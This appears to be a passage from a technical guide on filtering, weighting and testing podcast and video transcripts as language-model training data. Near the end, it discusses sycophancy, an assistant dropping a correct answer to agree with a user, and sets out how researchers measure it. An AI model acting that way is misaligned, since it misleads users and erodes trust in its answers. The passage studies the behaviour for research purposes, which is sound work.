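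Even a classifier with 95% accuracy can delete as much real content as advertising. If 5% of sentences are advertising and the classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds, then in 10,000 sentences it will correctly cut 475 advertising sentences and wrongly cut 475 others. Many of the wrongly cut sentences will probably come from product reviews and business news.

Cutting single sentences can also make the text worse. A filter can easily detect "This episode is sponsored by" but may miss the host's story about how well she sleeps on her new mattress. The advertisement then stays in the text without its disclosure. It is safer to find where the advertisement starts and ends and cut all of it, or to leave all of it in.

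Sign-offs do less harm, and people really say them. A developer can keep them in a small sample of transcripts and delete them from the rest.

### Reposted clips

Popular interviews circulate as full episodes, highlights and re-uploads. A model is more likely to memorize repeated text, and here the repetition also gives extra weight to hosts who already have large audiences.

Kandpal and colleagues treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their 20-word sequences. That works well for copied web pages but could easily miss two transcripts of the same speech. If the transcripts differ in a share *d* of their words, spread evenly, the share of 20-word sequences that still match is about

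(1 − *d*)²⁰

If one word in 100 differs, only 82% of the sequences match, and both transcripts stay in the dataset. The rule works only if the transcripts differ in fewer than about one word in 200. A re-uploaded clip can differ by more than that, because its compressed sound and different starting point change some of the words Whisper outputs. Comparing five-word sequences instead would allow the rule to work with differences in about one word in 50.

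Processing order also affects which duplicates the tool removes. It keeps a compact record of the sequences it has already processed. If a two-hour episode comes first, almost all of a five-minute clip from it will already be in the record, and the tool will drop the clip. If the clip comes first, only about 4% of the episode will be in the record, so the tool will keep both. Processing the longest transcripts first prevents this.

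Looser matching can flag separate episodes as duplicates, because church services, game shows and daily news bulletins repeat a lot of wording from one episode to the next. A developer should check some of the matches before deleting them.

### Toxicity filters

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) defines toxic text as profane, explicit, insulting or threatening. According to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), developers remove it mainly by blocking websites, searching for banned words and scoring documents with a classifier. Blocking websites does little to filter YouTube transcripts, because toxic and harmless videos share the same web domain.

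In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) compared a large web corpus before and after filtering with a banned-word list. Every feature of African American grammar they measured became rarer after filtering, presumably because people who swear casually online also tend to write informally.

Speech is also hard to filter for toxicity because people quote each other aloud without quotation marks, as when a historian reads out a racist letter or a witness repeats a threat. The Common Pile's toxicity classifiers were trained on labelled online comments, which are short and mostly in the writer's own voice, so the classifiers may not distinguish quoted abuse from the speaker's own. Kandpal and colleagues applied them to YouTube but exempted the parliamentary record.

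Long transcripts are also hard to filter. One abusive minute makes up less than 2% of an hour of talk, so a filter that scores the whole transcript will either miss that minute or throw away the other 59. Scoring short passages is more precise, but cutting one can leave a reply like "that's a disgusting thing to say" with nothing before it. It is usually better to cut the replies as well.

Removing toxic text from any source also has drawbacks. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) summarizes earlier experiments in which this filtering made models less likely to produce toxic text, but worse at recognizing it and at generalizing.

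### Quality classifiers

A quality classifier usually learns from text its makers consider good. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) cites research on a classifier trained to prefer Wikipedia, books and newswire, and concludes that such filters imply a judgment about whose values to prefer. Unscripted talk doesn't read like any of these, so it seems bound to score badly.

Popular quality filters can either lower or raise the share of transcripts. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 formats, and "audio transcript" made up 2.5% of the corpus. Filtering with FineWeb-Edu, which rates educational value, cut that share to 1.7%. DCLM-fasttext raised it to 5.1%, probably because its examples of good text are mostly conversations with GPT-4, and interviews have a similar back-and-forth. The category also includes newspaper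 interviews and court records, many of them edited by people, so raw ASR output could fare worse.

Deas and colleagues found something similar. Of the 16 filters they tested, 13 were more likely to drop web text in African American English than in mainstream English, but 11 gave higher scores to transcribed conversation in African American English than to song lyrics and tweets. This is only partly reassuring, because careful linguists made those transcripts and nobody compared them with written prose.

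A classifier can also reject transcripts for reasons unrelated to speech. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), a classifier favored short texts because of the examples it was trained on. Removing long documents from the good examples didn't fix this. The bias disappeared only when the researchers also matched the lengths of the bad examples. Podcast transcripts are among the longest documents in most collections, so that classifier would have rejected many of them regardless of their content.

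A good remedy is to rank transcripts only against other transcripts. Wettig and colleagues first decided how much text to take from each combination of topic and format, then used the quality filter to choose the best documents within each combination. Setting these amounts before filtering with FineWeb-Edu raised a small model's average score on nine tests from 54.2% to 56.2%.

### Personal details spoken aloud

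The pattern search in the Common Pile looks for personal details in their written form, such as an @ sign between two strings of letters. A caller who gives her email address on air says "jane dot smith at example dot com", and the search will miss it if Whisper transcribes it that way. The search will also miss phone numbers if the transcript spells out the digits or splits them between two sentences.

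A developer can convert spoken forms into written ones in a temporary copy, search that copy for personal details and redact the matching words in the original. This will also remove some harmless numbers, such as a radio station's phone number. It will miss the most sensitive details, such as "my neighbour Carol, the one who lost her licence", because they contain no pattern to search for. A language model can flag such passages for a person to review.

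### Rewriting by a language model

A language model could rewrite each transcript as clean prose, restoring punctuation, removing false starts, fixing obvious recognition errors and dropping the advertisements in one step. This would eliminate many of these problems, but the result would be the model's account of what someone said rather than a transcript.

*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) measured what such rewriting changes. It used written medical cases retold in patients' voices, so it is only indirect evidence about transcripts. Rewriting shortened one group of these stories from 261 words to 174 and another from 301 to 167, and made them sound more like a doctor's notes. In 34% of the rewrites, the model added a numeric age that the patient had not mentioned. Each medically relevant addition lowered the chance of answering a question about the case correctly by 1 percentage point.

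Even so, rewriting raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 points across the 11 models that could do it, so it may be worthwhile for a developer who wants only the medical facts. It is a poor choice for one who is adding speech to teach a model how people talk.

An invented example shows how small changes add up:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Transcript | i dunno it mighta been the new pills cause i got dizzy like two three times |
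| Punctuation only | I dunno, it mighta been the new pills, 'cause I got dizzy like two, three times. |
| Rewritten | My new medication made me dizzy on three occasions. |

The rewritten version is the easiest to read and would probably get the best score from a quality classifier. But the rewriting also turned a guess into a fact and an uncertain number into a definite one.

Repeated rewriting by a model introduces more errors. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had models rephrase 30 news documents repeatedly while trying to preserve the full meaning. The wording and meaning drifted quickly, and factual accuracy was still falling after 100 rounds. Transcript pipelines use far fewer rounds, but one with separate passes for punctuation, tidying and translation still rewrites the text three times.

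Rewriting also makes it less clear who owns the text. Kandpal and colleagues avoided text generated by language models because nobody has established whether a developer can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

### Machine-voiced podcasts and videos

Podcasts, like automated YouTube channels, can contain model output. Google added a podcast generator to its NotebookLM research tool in September 2024. *AI-generated podcasts* (2025) reports that a year later, a company called Inception Point AI was producing 3,000 episodes a week for its 5,000 podcasts. That is 156,000 episodes a year, or about 2% of the rate at which all English-language podcasters published in mid-2020.

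Ordinary filters may favour machine-generated shows. Their audio has no background noise, speech recognizers transcribe it accurately, and their scripts often explain educational subjects in an orderly way. Hesitations don't prove that a person is talking. *MoonCast* (2025) describes a podcast generator and includes the prompt for the language model that writes its scripts. The model is instructed to use "um", "uh", repetition and loose grammar, in a style close to the output of speech recognition.

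Publishing records are probably more useful than the text for finding machine-written scripts. A feed that releases 20 episodes a day, or a company with thousands of shows, is easy to spot. Platform labels help when uploaders use them honestly. A developer should not delete every recording with a synthetic voice, because some people, including people who cannot speak, use one to read scripts they wrote themselves. Using only recordings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 avoids nearly all machine-written scripts but loses everything said since.

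### Chatbots' favourite words in human speech

Model output can also reach transcripts through people. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked in podcasts for words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve". The latest version of their study covers 824,634 conversational episodes up to April 2026. They compared each word's use with a prediction based on other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than predicted.

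It then fell below its old level, perhaps because people had started to associate it with AI. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated. In an accompanying experiment, 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". When they later described new pictures aloud without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the other 23% of the time.

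A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), found similar results when it compared 22 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts before and after 2022. Words associated with chatbots became moderately more common overall, while their synonyms barely changed in frequency. However, "crucial" and "realm", which are also associated with chatbots, became significantly less common.

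Podcasts with machine-generated voices could have affected the larger study. Its test for spontaneous speech relied on speakers taking turns and on features such as filler words, so a generated conversation between two hesitant hosts might well pass. The use of "delve" peaked before NotebookLM could make podcasts, so NotebookLM is unlikely to explain that rise, but it could have affected the later figures.

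Yakura and colleagues conclude that human speech is no longer a source of training data independent of models, which matters because models trained mostly on other models' output can lose variety. They are right in principle, but the amounts are tiny so far. In Anderson and colleagues' podcasts, "delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words. In a corpus of 3.5 billion words, the size of the Common Pile's YouTube text, that increase would add about 5,000 uses. A few thousand machine-written episodes would add far more model output, so a developer should deal with those first.

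### Source labels

A developer can also tell the model what kind of text it is reading. A label at the top of a document might read "podcast, machine transcript, Whisper large-v3, March 2026". The model then learns to predict

P(next token | the label, the text so far)

and can keep the habits of transcripts apart from those of other text. Take again the name that a recognizer misspells the same way in 600 of 1,000 transcripts. If 100 web articles spell it correctly, the wrong spelling still wins by 600 to 500 without labels. With labels, the model can learn that the misspelling belongs to transcripts, and use the right one when it writes an article.

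Wettig and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which labelling documents by their source improved performance. The study did not cover transcripts, so it is a reasonable guess that labelling would help with them too. Labels could also hurt performance if the model ties what it learned from podcasts too closely to the label and fails to use it elsewhere. Leaving the label off some documents should reduce this risk.

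The label should include the recognizer and its version. Yakura and colleagues noticed that "um" became unnaturally common in YouTube's transcripts from around May 2020. They suspect YouTube had switched to a recognizer that writes fillers down, so they transcribed all their podcasts with a single model. Without a record of the version, a developer could mistake a software update for a change in how people talk.

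### Choosing the mixture weight

The simplest method is to use every source once, which lets the largest sources dominate. Kandpal and colleagues adjusted each source's weight by judgment, guided by their models trained on single sources. They also tried an automatic method, which did no better.

Wettig and colleagues used a more systematic method to choose the mixture. They trained 512 very small models, each on 1 billion tokens with a different random mixture, and measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to two tests, MMLU (exam questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene). They then fitted a statistical model to predict the results from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted results. The 512 training runs took about 360 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, much less than one full-size run.

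| Mixture | Share of audio transcripts |
|---|---|
| Original web corpus | 2.5% |
| Tuned to HellaSwag | 1.2% |
| Tuned to MMLU | 0.2% |
| Tuned to both | 0.1% |

Tuning to both tests almost eliminated transcripts, but this could happen even if transcripts don't harm a model. The shares must add up to 100%, so a source loses share when another helps more with the chosen tests, and academic writing and tutorials helped a great deal. Neither test measures how well a model follows a conversation. Wettig and colleagues also warn that the predicted mixtures are sensitive to noise and may not suit larger models.

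A developer who wants transcripts for their conversational language therefore has to include spoken language in the tests that set the weights. Otherwise the search will remove the transcripts because they don't improve scores on tests of other abilities.

### An order of work

This order starts after the checks for invented text and wrong languages. Each step works on a copy, so the developer can undo it.

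1. Store the original transcript with the show, date, recognizer version and permission record.
2. Merge reposts, starting with the longest transcripts and comparing five-word sequences. Keep one version and record how many copies there were.
3. Flag shows that publish implausibly often or carry an AI label, and listen to a few episodes of each. Exclude machine-written ones or give them their own label.
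4. Cut whole advertising segments. Read 200 of the cuts, and if more than about 20 contain real content, make the classifier stricter about what it calls an advertisement.
5. Convert spoken addresses and numbers to written form in a temporary copy, then redact them in the transcript.
6. Score toxicity by passage. Before choosing a threshold, read 100 high-scoring passages and count how many are abuse, slang or quotation.
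7. Rank transcripts for quality only against transcripts of similar length, and drop the worst few percent.
8. Restore punctuation without changing any words.
9. Repeat the earlier checks for unequal losses by show, language and dialect.
10. Add source labels, and leave them off perhaps one document in ten.
11. Choose the number of passes, using tests that include conversation. Write down whether a measurement or a guess decided it, so that nobody later mistakes one for the other.

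## Testing what transcripts do to a model's abilities

Instead of guessing how much weight to give transcripts in the training mixture, a developer can run an ablation, which here means training two otherwise identical models, one with transcripts and one without. Comparing the models shows whether transcripts helped, but not how much of the difference came from spoken style and how much from machine transcription errors.

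### Four models that separate the causes

Telling the causes apart takes at least four models of the same size, trained with the same method on the same number of tokens. The first trains on written text about the subjects of the recordings, the second on word-for-word human transcripts of the recordings, the third on machine transcripts of the same recordings, and the fourth on cleaned copies of those machine transcripts.

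| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Human transcripts against written text | Spoken style |
| Machine transcripts against human transcripts | Machine error |
| Cleaned against uncleaned machine transcripts | Cleaning |

Suppose the four models score 60, 57, 56 and 59 on a test of general knowledge. Spoken style then lowers the score by 3 points, machine error lowers it by 1 more, and cleaning raises it by 3. A developer who had trained only the first and third models would see a 4-point loss and might pay for a better recognizer, which could recover only about 1 of those points. Cleaning raises the score by more than the errors lowered it, so it must do something besides correct them, such as making the speech more like writing.

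Each comparison works only if the texts are otherwise alike. The human and machine transcripts should follow the same rules for punctuation and filler words, or the second comparison will measure differences in style as well as transcription errors. Written text is harder to match to speech because, for example, football writers and football podcasters are mostly different people. Using speech and writing by the same people, such as lectures and the lecturers' own notes, reduces this problem.

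Cleaning also shortens transcripts. If it removes a fifth of the tokens, the fourth model needs 25% more recordings to reach the same total, so it learns from more material. Training a fifth model on cleaned text from the original recordings alone would show how much the extra material matters.

Chance differences between training runs can hide a small effect. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, a developer needs about eight runs of each model to measure a difference to within about 1 point.

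Human transcripts are likely to be the scarcest data for this test. The 1.7-billion-parameter models that Kandpal and colleagues used to compare sources each needed 28 billion tokens, which would take 2.1 million hours of speech, or about 530,000 hours repeated four times. Keeping 90% of the training text the same for every model and changing only the other 10% would reduce this to about 53,000 hours with four repeats, but it would also make any effect smaller and harder to detect.

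### What FlauBERT-Oral measured

FlauBERT-Oral, the French project that transcribed 350,000 hours of television and radio, was an early direct test of how transcripts affect a model's abilities. Pelloin and colleagues tried four ways of using their 19 GB of transcripts. They took FlauBERT, a model trained on 71 GB of mostly web text, and trained it further on the transcripts. They also trained a new model on a balanced mix of transcripts and written text, and two new models on transcripts alone. One of these two used FlauBERT's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and the other used a new tokenizer fitted to the transcripts.

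They tested the models on three tasks:

- **Hotel booking:** label the parts of a phone request, such as the city and the type of room.
- **News classification:** sort short television news items into 14 categories.
- **Parsing:** link each word in a conversation to the word it depends on grammatically, and name the relation.

| Model | Hotel booking, error rate | News score after 1 pass | News score after 10 passes | Parsing, correct links |
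|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written text only | 12.40% | 0.780 | 0.809 | 85.55% |
| Written text only, full stops added to the input | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 87.48% |
| Written text, then transcripts | 11.98% | 0.784 | 0.817 | 86.81% |
| Mix of both | 12.47% | 0.791 | 0.820 | 86.33% |
| Transcripts only, old tokenizer | 12.43% | 0.811 | 0.824 | 87.65% |
| Transcripts only, new tokenizer | 12.24% | 0.798 | 0.824 | 87.54% |

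The hotel-booking results don't show a benefit. The best speech-trained model lowered the error rate by 0.42 points, but the margin of error on each figure was about 0.7. Pelloin and colleagues suspect they understated the benefit, because they trained the models for this task on error-free transcripts and then tested them on machine transcripts.

On news, the best speech-only model led by 0.031 after one pass through the task's training examples and by 0.015 after ten. Part of the lead may come from familiarity with the stories. The pretraining recordings included the evening news from the same four channels in the same years, so the speech-trained models had probably already seen many of the test stories, though not their categories.

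Parsing is a better test of spoken style because the test conversations included family dinners and work meetings, which are unlike television news. The best speech-only model beat the written-text model by 2.1 points, but most of this advantage came from familiarity with unpunctuated text rather than knowledge of speech. The test transcripts had no punctuation, which the written-text model had learned to expect. Adding a full stop to the end of each utterance closed 92% of the gap, and the remaining 0.17 points are within the variation between runs.

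The speech-only model with the old tokenizer lost its lead in parsing on words outside the recognizer's fixed vocabulary. Its score fell by 13.97 points to about 73.7%, while the written-text model's fell by 11.45 points to about 74.1%. The recognizer could not output those words, so the transcripts used for training did not contain them. The model trained on both kinds of text scored about 74.4%, which suggests that some written text can make up for the gap in vocabulary.

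FlauBERT-Oral compares only the first and third of the four models, and their training texts differ in subject, punctuation and amount. Both models are small, at 137 million parameters, and learned to fill in hidden words instead of continuing a text. Such models are useful for labelling text, but their results don't show how transcripts affect a model that writes answers.

### Lecture transcripts in a generative model

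No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to make any of the three comparisons for a generative model trained on text alone. The closest is in *2.5 Years in Class* (2025), which describes a training set built from 22,000 hours of lecture videos. Researchers at Zhejiang University and Alibaba transcribed the lectures with Whisper large-v3, had a large language model rewrite the transcripts more fluently, and combined the result with still images and the text on the slides. They then used the set to continue training a model that takes in both images and text.

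The model averaged 31.1% on seven tests when trained with the rewritten transcripts and 26.2% with the raw ones, seeing one worked example before each question. This is a version of the third comparison, and the cleaned transcripts gave a score 4.9 points higher. But the rewriting model had 72 billion parameters, ten times as many as the model in training, and the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from correcting recognition errors, removing spoken style or adding the larger model's own knowledge.

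Even with raw transcripts, the lectures gave a higher average score than two collections of illustrated web pages, which gave 22.8% and 20.7%. This is weak evidence about speech, because the lectures cover mathematics and science, as several of the tests do, and their images are in a sensible order. It does show that raw machine transcripts of well-chosen recordings can be part of a better training set than web pages.

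The researchers suggest that raw transcripts may damage a model's language ability, because they are much harder for a language model to predict than ordinary text. That is possible, but text can be hard to predict simply because it differs from the model's training data. All seven tests also involve images, so none measures language ability on its own.

### The interleaved speech and text study

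In the largest recent experiment, Udandarao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on speech and text together (*Data-Centric Lessons to Improve Speech-Language Pretraining*). They started with a trained text model of 2.8 billion parameters and more than 10 million hours of web audio. They transcribed the audio and, as the OpenMOSS team had done, mixed chunks of sound and text within each sequence. These interleaved sequences made up 40% of the training data, and ordinary text made up the rest.

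They then changed one thing at a time and measured how well the model answered spoken and written questions. Guessing would score 25% on the spoken ones. The written tests in the table are MMLU and CoreEN, which averages nine English tests, mostly of common sense and general knowledge.

| Training | Spoken questions | CoreEN | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting text model | Not tested | 62.4% | 62.2% |
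| Web audio in long chunks (19 seconds on average) | 37.6% | 60.4% | 63.9% |
| Web audio in short chunks (5 seconds on average) | 40.7% | 60.4% | 64.1% |
| Short chunks, plus synthetic speech from educational web pages | 41.5% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| Short chunks, plus synthetic spoken questions and answers | 47.9% | 60.4% | 66.2% |

The study shows that a model can train on a lot of transcribed speech without losing much of its ability with text. If the 40% is a share of tokens, and the sequences present equal amounts of speech as audio and as text, transcripts made up roughly 9% of the training tokens. That is many times their share in the Common Pile, yet CoreEN fell by only 2 points and MMLU rose.

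The study can't isolate the effect of the transcripts, because the models also trained on ordinary text throughout and no matching model received only that text. The ordinary text could have raised the MMLU score while the speech lowered it, or the reverse. The final version of the model, which also used the synthetic data, improved from 47.1% to 71.9% on school mathematics problems, but podcasts are unlikely to have caused that gain.

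The synthetic data gives some support to the complaint that speech contains little knowledge. Udandarao and colleagues sorted samples of their data by topic and found that entertainment, sports, religion and social life dominated the web audio, while science, health, education and finance were rare. Replacing about a third of the audio data with synthetic questions and answers raised MMLU by 2.1 points. However, GPT-4o wrote those answers with step-by-step reasoning, and their format resembles the tests, so the gain doesn't come from subject matter alone.

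Results from spoken questions are especially hard to apply to a text-only model. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) examined the internal computations of speech language models as they processed speech. The word being spoken was often among the ten most likely words at some stage of the computation, as if the model were transcribing. This pattern was clearest in models that had started as text models and were then trained on interleaved data, and models that showed it more also answered more knowledge questions correctly. So a model that improves on spoken questions may only have become better at using what it had already learned from text.

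### Training on damaged text

Research on scanned documents has come closest to the second comparison, machine error. In *An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models*, Todorov and Colavizza (2022) trained pairs of identical models, one on the output of scanning software and the other on a corrected version of the same documents. The software got 15% of words wrong in English, 19% in French, 54% in Dutch and 81% in German. For each word, they listed the words each model treated as most similar to it and counted how many appeared on both lists.

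The models in a pair disagreed more when the scans were worse. Older, simpler models were more stable than transformers, the type of network behind current language models. But the largest corpus had only 16 million characters, far too few to train a transformer properly, so the ranking may not hold for large training runs. The overlap measures only how much the errors changed a model, not how much worse they made it at any task.

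*olmOCR* (2025), a more recent paper about a tool that extracts text from PDFs, did measure performance. The tool's developers took a 7-billion-parameter model late in pretraining and trained it further on 50 billion tokens from academic PDFs, extracted either by an older tool or by theirs. The model averaged 53.9% on six tests with the older tool's text and 55.2% with the new tool's. HellaSwag, the test of everyday scenes, rose from 57.4% to 62.6% and accounted for about 70% of the total improvement. MMLU was 61.1% with both, so testing on MMLU alone would not have shown the benefit of better extraction.

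Pure gibberish in the training data does little harm to a model. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on web text mixed with sequences of random tokens. When gibberish made up 5% of the data, the models' prediction error on clean text rose by 0.2%, and at 20% it rose by about 1%. Average accuracy on four classification tasks was 71.2% with no gibberish and 71.3% with 20%.

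Ru and colleagues explain this with a proof that assumes clean and noisy text never overlap. A model can recognize gibberish from its first few tokens, so whatever it learns about gibberish barely affects its predictions for real sentences. Recognition errors don't fit this assumption. A mistranscription such as "She did take the fifty milligram dose" is an ordinary sentence, so the model can't recognize it as noise. The result is therefore more relevant to garbled passages than to wrong words in good sentences, and it has little bearing on errors that a recognizer makes the same way every time.

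The same experiment also shows that lower prediction error does not always mean higher classification accuracy. Models trained with added tokens from a narrow part of the vocabulary predicted clean text better than models trained with the same amount of fully random noise. But with one kind of classifier, their average accuracy was lower, at 69.8% compared with 71.1%. With a second kind of classifier, this gap disappeared.

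Text without errors can also harm a model. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) compares the effects of continued pretraining on ordinary Twitter/X posts and on two kinds of "junk": short posts that were very popular and posts written to grab attention. The junk made the models worse at a range of tasks, and several attempts to repair them didn't fully work. Clips and highlights resemble viral posts more than a two-hour interview does, so a developer who selects them by views should test them separately from full episodes.

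### Training on conversation

The best evidence for the first comparison, spoken style, comes from research on how children learn language. CHILDES is a large collection of transcripts of children talking with their parents and other adults. People made the transcripts, so models trained on them are better evidence about conversation than about recognition errors.

In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on about 29 million words from each of five sources. One test measured how well the models could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The other measured how closely their judgments of similarity in word meaning matched people's, with 1 as a perfect match.

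| Training text | Grammar | Word meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with children | 78.3% | 0.24 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 0.32 |
| Film and television subtitles | 81.0% | 0.38 |
| Conversations written by GPT-4 | 78.5% | 0.42 |
| Mixture of speech, stories and Wikipedia | 82.9% | 0.42 |

Subtitles beat Wikipedia on both tests, so conversation as such did not hurt. Training on CHILDES, which consists of talk with small children, produced much weaker knowledge of word meanings, probably because such talk is so repetitive. About 90% of CHILDES comes from children aged two to five, so podcasts are likely to be closer to the subtitles than to CHILDES, although scriptwriters leave out most of the false starts and interruptions of real speech. The mixture did best on grammar, which is a reason to add speech to written text rather than replace written text with speech.

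The type of model also matters. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with RoBERTa, which fills in hidden words as FlauBERT does, subtitles still scored slightly higher than Wikipedia on grammar but much lower on word meaning, at 0.20 against 0.34. Shuffling the utterances within the conversations with children lowered grammar scores by about 1 point for GPT-2 and 2.4 points for RoBERTa, even though the test uses single sentences. The GPT-2 difference is within the variation between runs, but keeping a podcast's turns in order is an easy precaution.

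Which training source produces the higher score can depend on the test. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on transcripts of speech to children with models trained on equal amounts of Wikipedia text, in English, French and German. The English GPT-2 models both scored 61% on BLiMP, a broad grammar test. The speech model scored higher on Zorro, a grammar test with a simpler vocabulary (76% to 69%), but lower on a test of matching verbs to their subjects (60% to 71%). It also scored lower on the verb test in French and German.

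The speech-trained models did especially well on grammar involving questions, partly because about 40% of the English utterances to children were questions. A model is also more likely to judge a sentence correctly if the words appeared often in its training data. The researchers therefore built a new test with common and rare words from both sources, and training on speech to children still gave no advantage. A developer comparing podcasts with web text should balance the vocabulary in the same way.

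These tests use isolated sentences, so they can't show whether a model can follow a conversation. Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, added a test of this. They trained a small model on 10 million words of dialogue between children and caregivers, then tested whether it could pick a child's real reply over a random reply of the same length. It was correct 64.3% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a standard model trained on more varied text. On BLiMP, however, the dialogue model scored 56.1% and the standard one 72.2%.

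The 6-point gain is encouraging but may overstate the model's general conversational skill, because the test conversations came from the same collection as the training data. Training had already exposed the dialogue model to how these families talk and how the transcripts look. A fairer test would use a different kind of conversation, such as phone calls.

### Which tests notice what

There is therefore some support for the claims that speech tends to contain less knowledge than educational text and that it can help a model learn which reply fits. Whether a developer sees the drawback or the benefit depends largely on which tests they run.

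| Possible effect of transcripts | Tests likely to show it | Tests likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Less general knowledge | MMLU and other factual questions | Choosing the next turn in a conversation |
| Better grasp of conversation | Choosing the next turn, or spotting an irrelevant reply | MMLU, and grammar tests on single sentences |
| Knowledge that exists only in recordings | Questions written from episodes on subjects the web hardly covers | MMLU |
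| Wrong spellings of names | Asking for the names of presenters and guests | Nearly all standard tests |
| Familiarity with unpunctuated text | The same test with and without punctuation | Any test in only one of these forms |

*Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025) tests conversational ability with 2,250 items that check whether a model prefers replies that follow the ordinary rules of conversation, such as being relevant and giving enough information. Small models trained on under 100 million words did better than those trained on under 10 million, but still worse than children. The items give almost no background to each exchange, so the test is a poor measure of whether a model can follow an hour-long discussion.

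The mixture that an automatic method chooses also depends on the method's goal. Tuning to MMLU and HellaSwag almost eliminated transcripts, but *DoReMi* (2023) gives more weight to sources that a small model still predicts worse than a reference model does. It raised the share of YouTube subtitles in the Pile from 0.42% to 5.02% when the small model had 280 million parameters, and to 1.59% when it had 1 billion. These two results differ threefold, which is a reason not to trust either number much.

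The low knowledge density of speech matters less when transcripts are a small part of the mixture. Even gibberish, which contains no knowledge, barely affected the small models that Ru and colleagues trained when it made up 5% of the data. If podcast transcripts make up 1% of the mixture, the model is therefore unlikely to lose much knowledge, unless the transcripts contain many consistent errors. At 20% or 30%, transcripts replace enough other text to cause a serious loss of knowledge, which choosing lectures over celebrity interviews would probably reduce.

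Nobody has measured how many transcripts a model needs before it gets better at conversation. A developer could find out by training models on data that is 0%, 1%, 5% and 20% transcripts and reporting the knowledge and conversation scores separately, because an average can hide changes in both. If a suite has ten knowledge tests and one conversation test, a 1-point loss on each knowledge test cancels out a 10-point gain on the conversation test, and the average stays the same.

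## Testing what transcripts do to behaviour and values

Tests of knowledge and conversation reveal little about how a model will treat the person using it. The claim to test is that podcasts and video teach a model certain habits of talk and a mix of opinions, and that some of these remain in the finished assistant. This is plausible, because a model can't predict what hosts will say next without learning how they talk and what they think. But a model that can imitate a host won't necessarily behave like one by default, since it also learns to predict villains in novels and assistants don't usually talk like villains.

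### Five routes from transcripts to conduct

**Confident assertion.** Podcast hosts rarely cite sources, and a transcript has no links or footnotes. A model that picked up this habit would make more claims without a source or caveat, including false ones. To measure this, a tester can take questions that all the models under comparison get wrong and count how often each model answers without hedging. Using only those questions separates overconfidence from ignorance. The effect could also go the other way, because people often hedge when they talk ("I think", "I could be wrong"). Verbatim transcripts might make a model less assertive, while transcripts rewritten as tidy prose might make it more assertive.

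Transcripts include hosts reading advertisements and asking their audience to subscribe. A model trained on them might therefore recommend sponsors' products or end its answers with an appeal to viewers. A tester can check for product recommendations by asking ordinary questions in which a product could come up, such as how to sleep better, and counting the brands mentioned. If the advertisements influence the model, brands that advertise heavily in the transcripts should come up more often than rivals of similar size that don't. Without this comparison, the tester can't separate the effect of advertising from that of popularity.

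**Agreement.** Interviewers who want their guests to come back seldom contradict them. A model might learn that the normal response to a claim is to go along with it, which researchers call sycophancy when an assistant does it to a user. The usual test counts how often a model drops a correct answer after the user suggests a wrong one. That count mixes up how strongly the suggestion pulled and how sure the model was to begin with. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate the two. If *a* is the model's own answer and *x* the suggested one, they calculate

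gap = log P(*a*) − log P(*x*)

with and without the suggestion, and call the fall in the gap the "push". Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and a wrong one 10%, and these become 50% and 40% after the user suggests the wrong one. The gap falls from 2.08 to 0.22, a push of 1.86, although the model still picks the right answer.

**Opinions.** If a few hosts supply much of the political or religious talk, the model's answers on those subjects might shift toward the hosts' views. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to measure this. The researchers collected 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, sampled five answers to each, and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%. Moral questions matter as much as party politics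 here because recorded sermons are common among podcasts.

Without speaker labels, a host's summary of a view she is about to attack can look like her own opinion. A model could then attribute to people things they never said, or learn a claim from a passage that refutes it. To test for this, developers can train two models on the same two-person episodes, one with speaker labels and one without, and ask each model who made particular statements in them. Guessing would score 50%. Adding speaker labels can fix this problem without changing who is in the data.

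### The nearest experiments

No published experiment seems to have trained matched models with and without podcast or video transcripts and compared their opinions or conduct. Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) came closest in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*. They gave BERT, a small model that fills in missing words, extra training on a week of coronavirus coverage from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or NPR. The model then filled in blanks in sentences based on survey questions, such as whether closing most businesses was "necessary" or "unnecessary". Its preferences correlated at 0.46 with the answers of each outlet's own audience, compared with 0.27 for BERT without the extra training.

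Versions trained on television or radio transcripts performed about as well as those trained on web articles. This suggests that a model can pick up an outlet's outlook from transcribed speech about as well as from written news. But the extra training for each version consisted entirely of one outlet's coverage, which is an extreme case, and nobody turned the resulting models into assistants.

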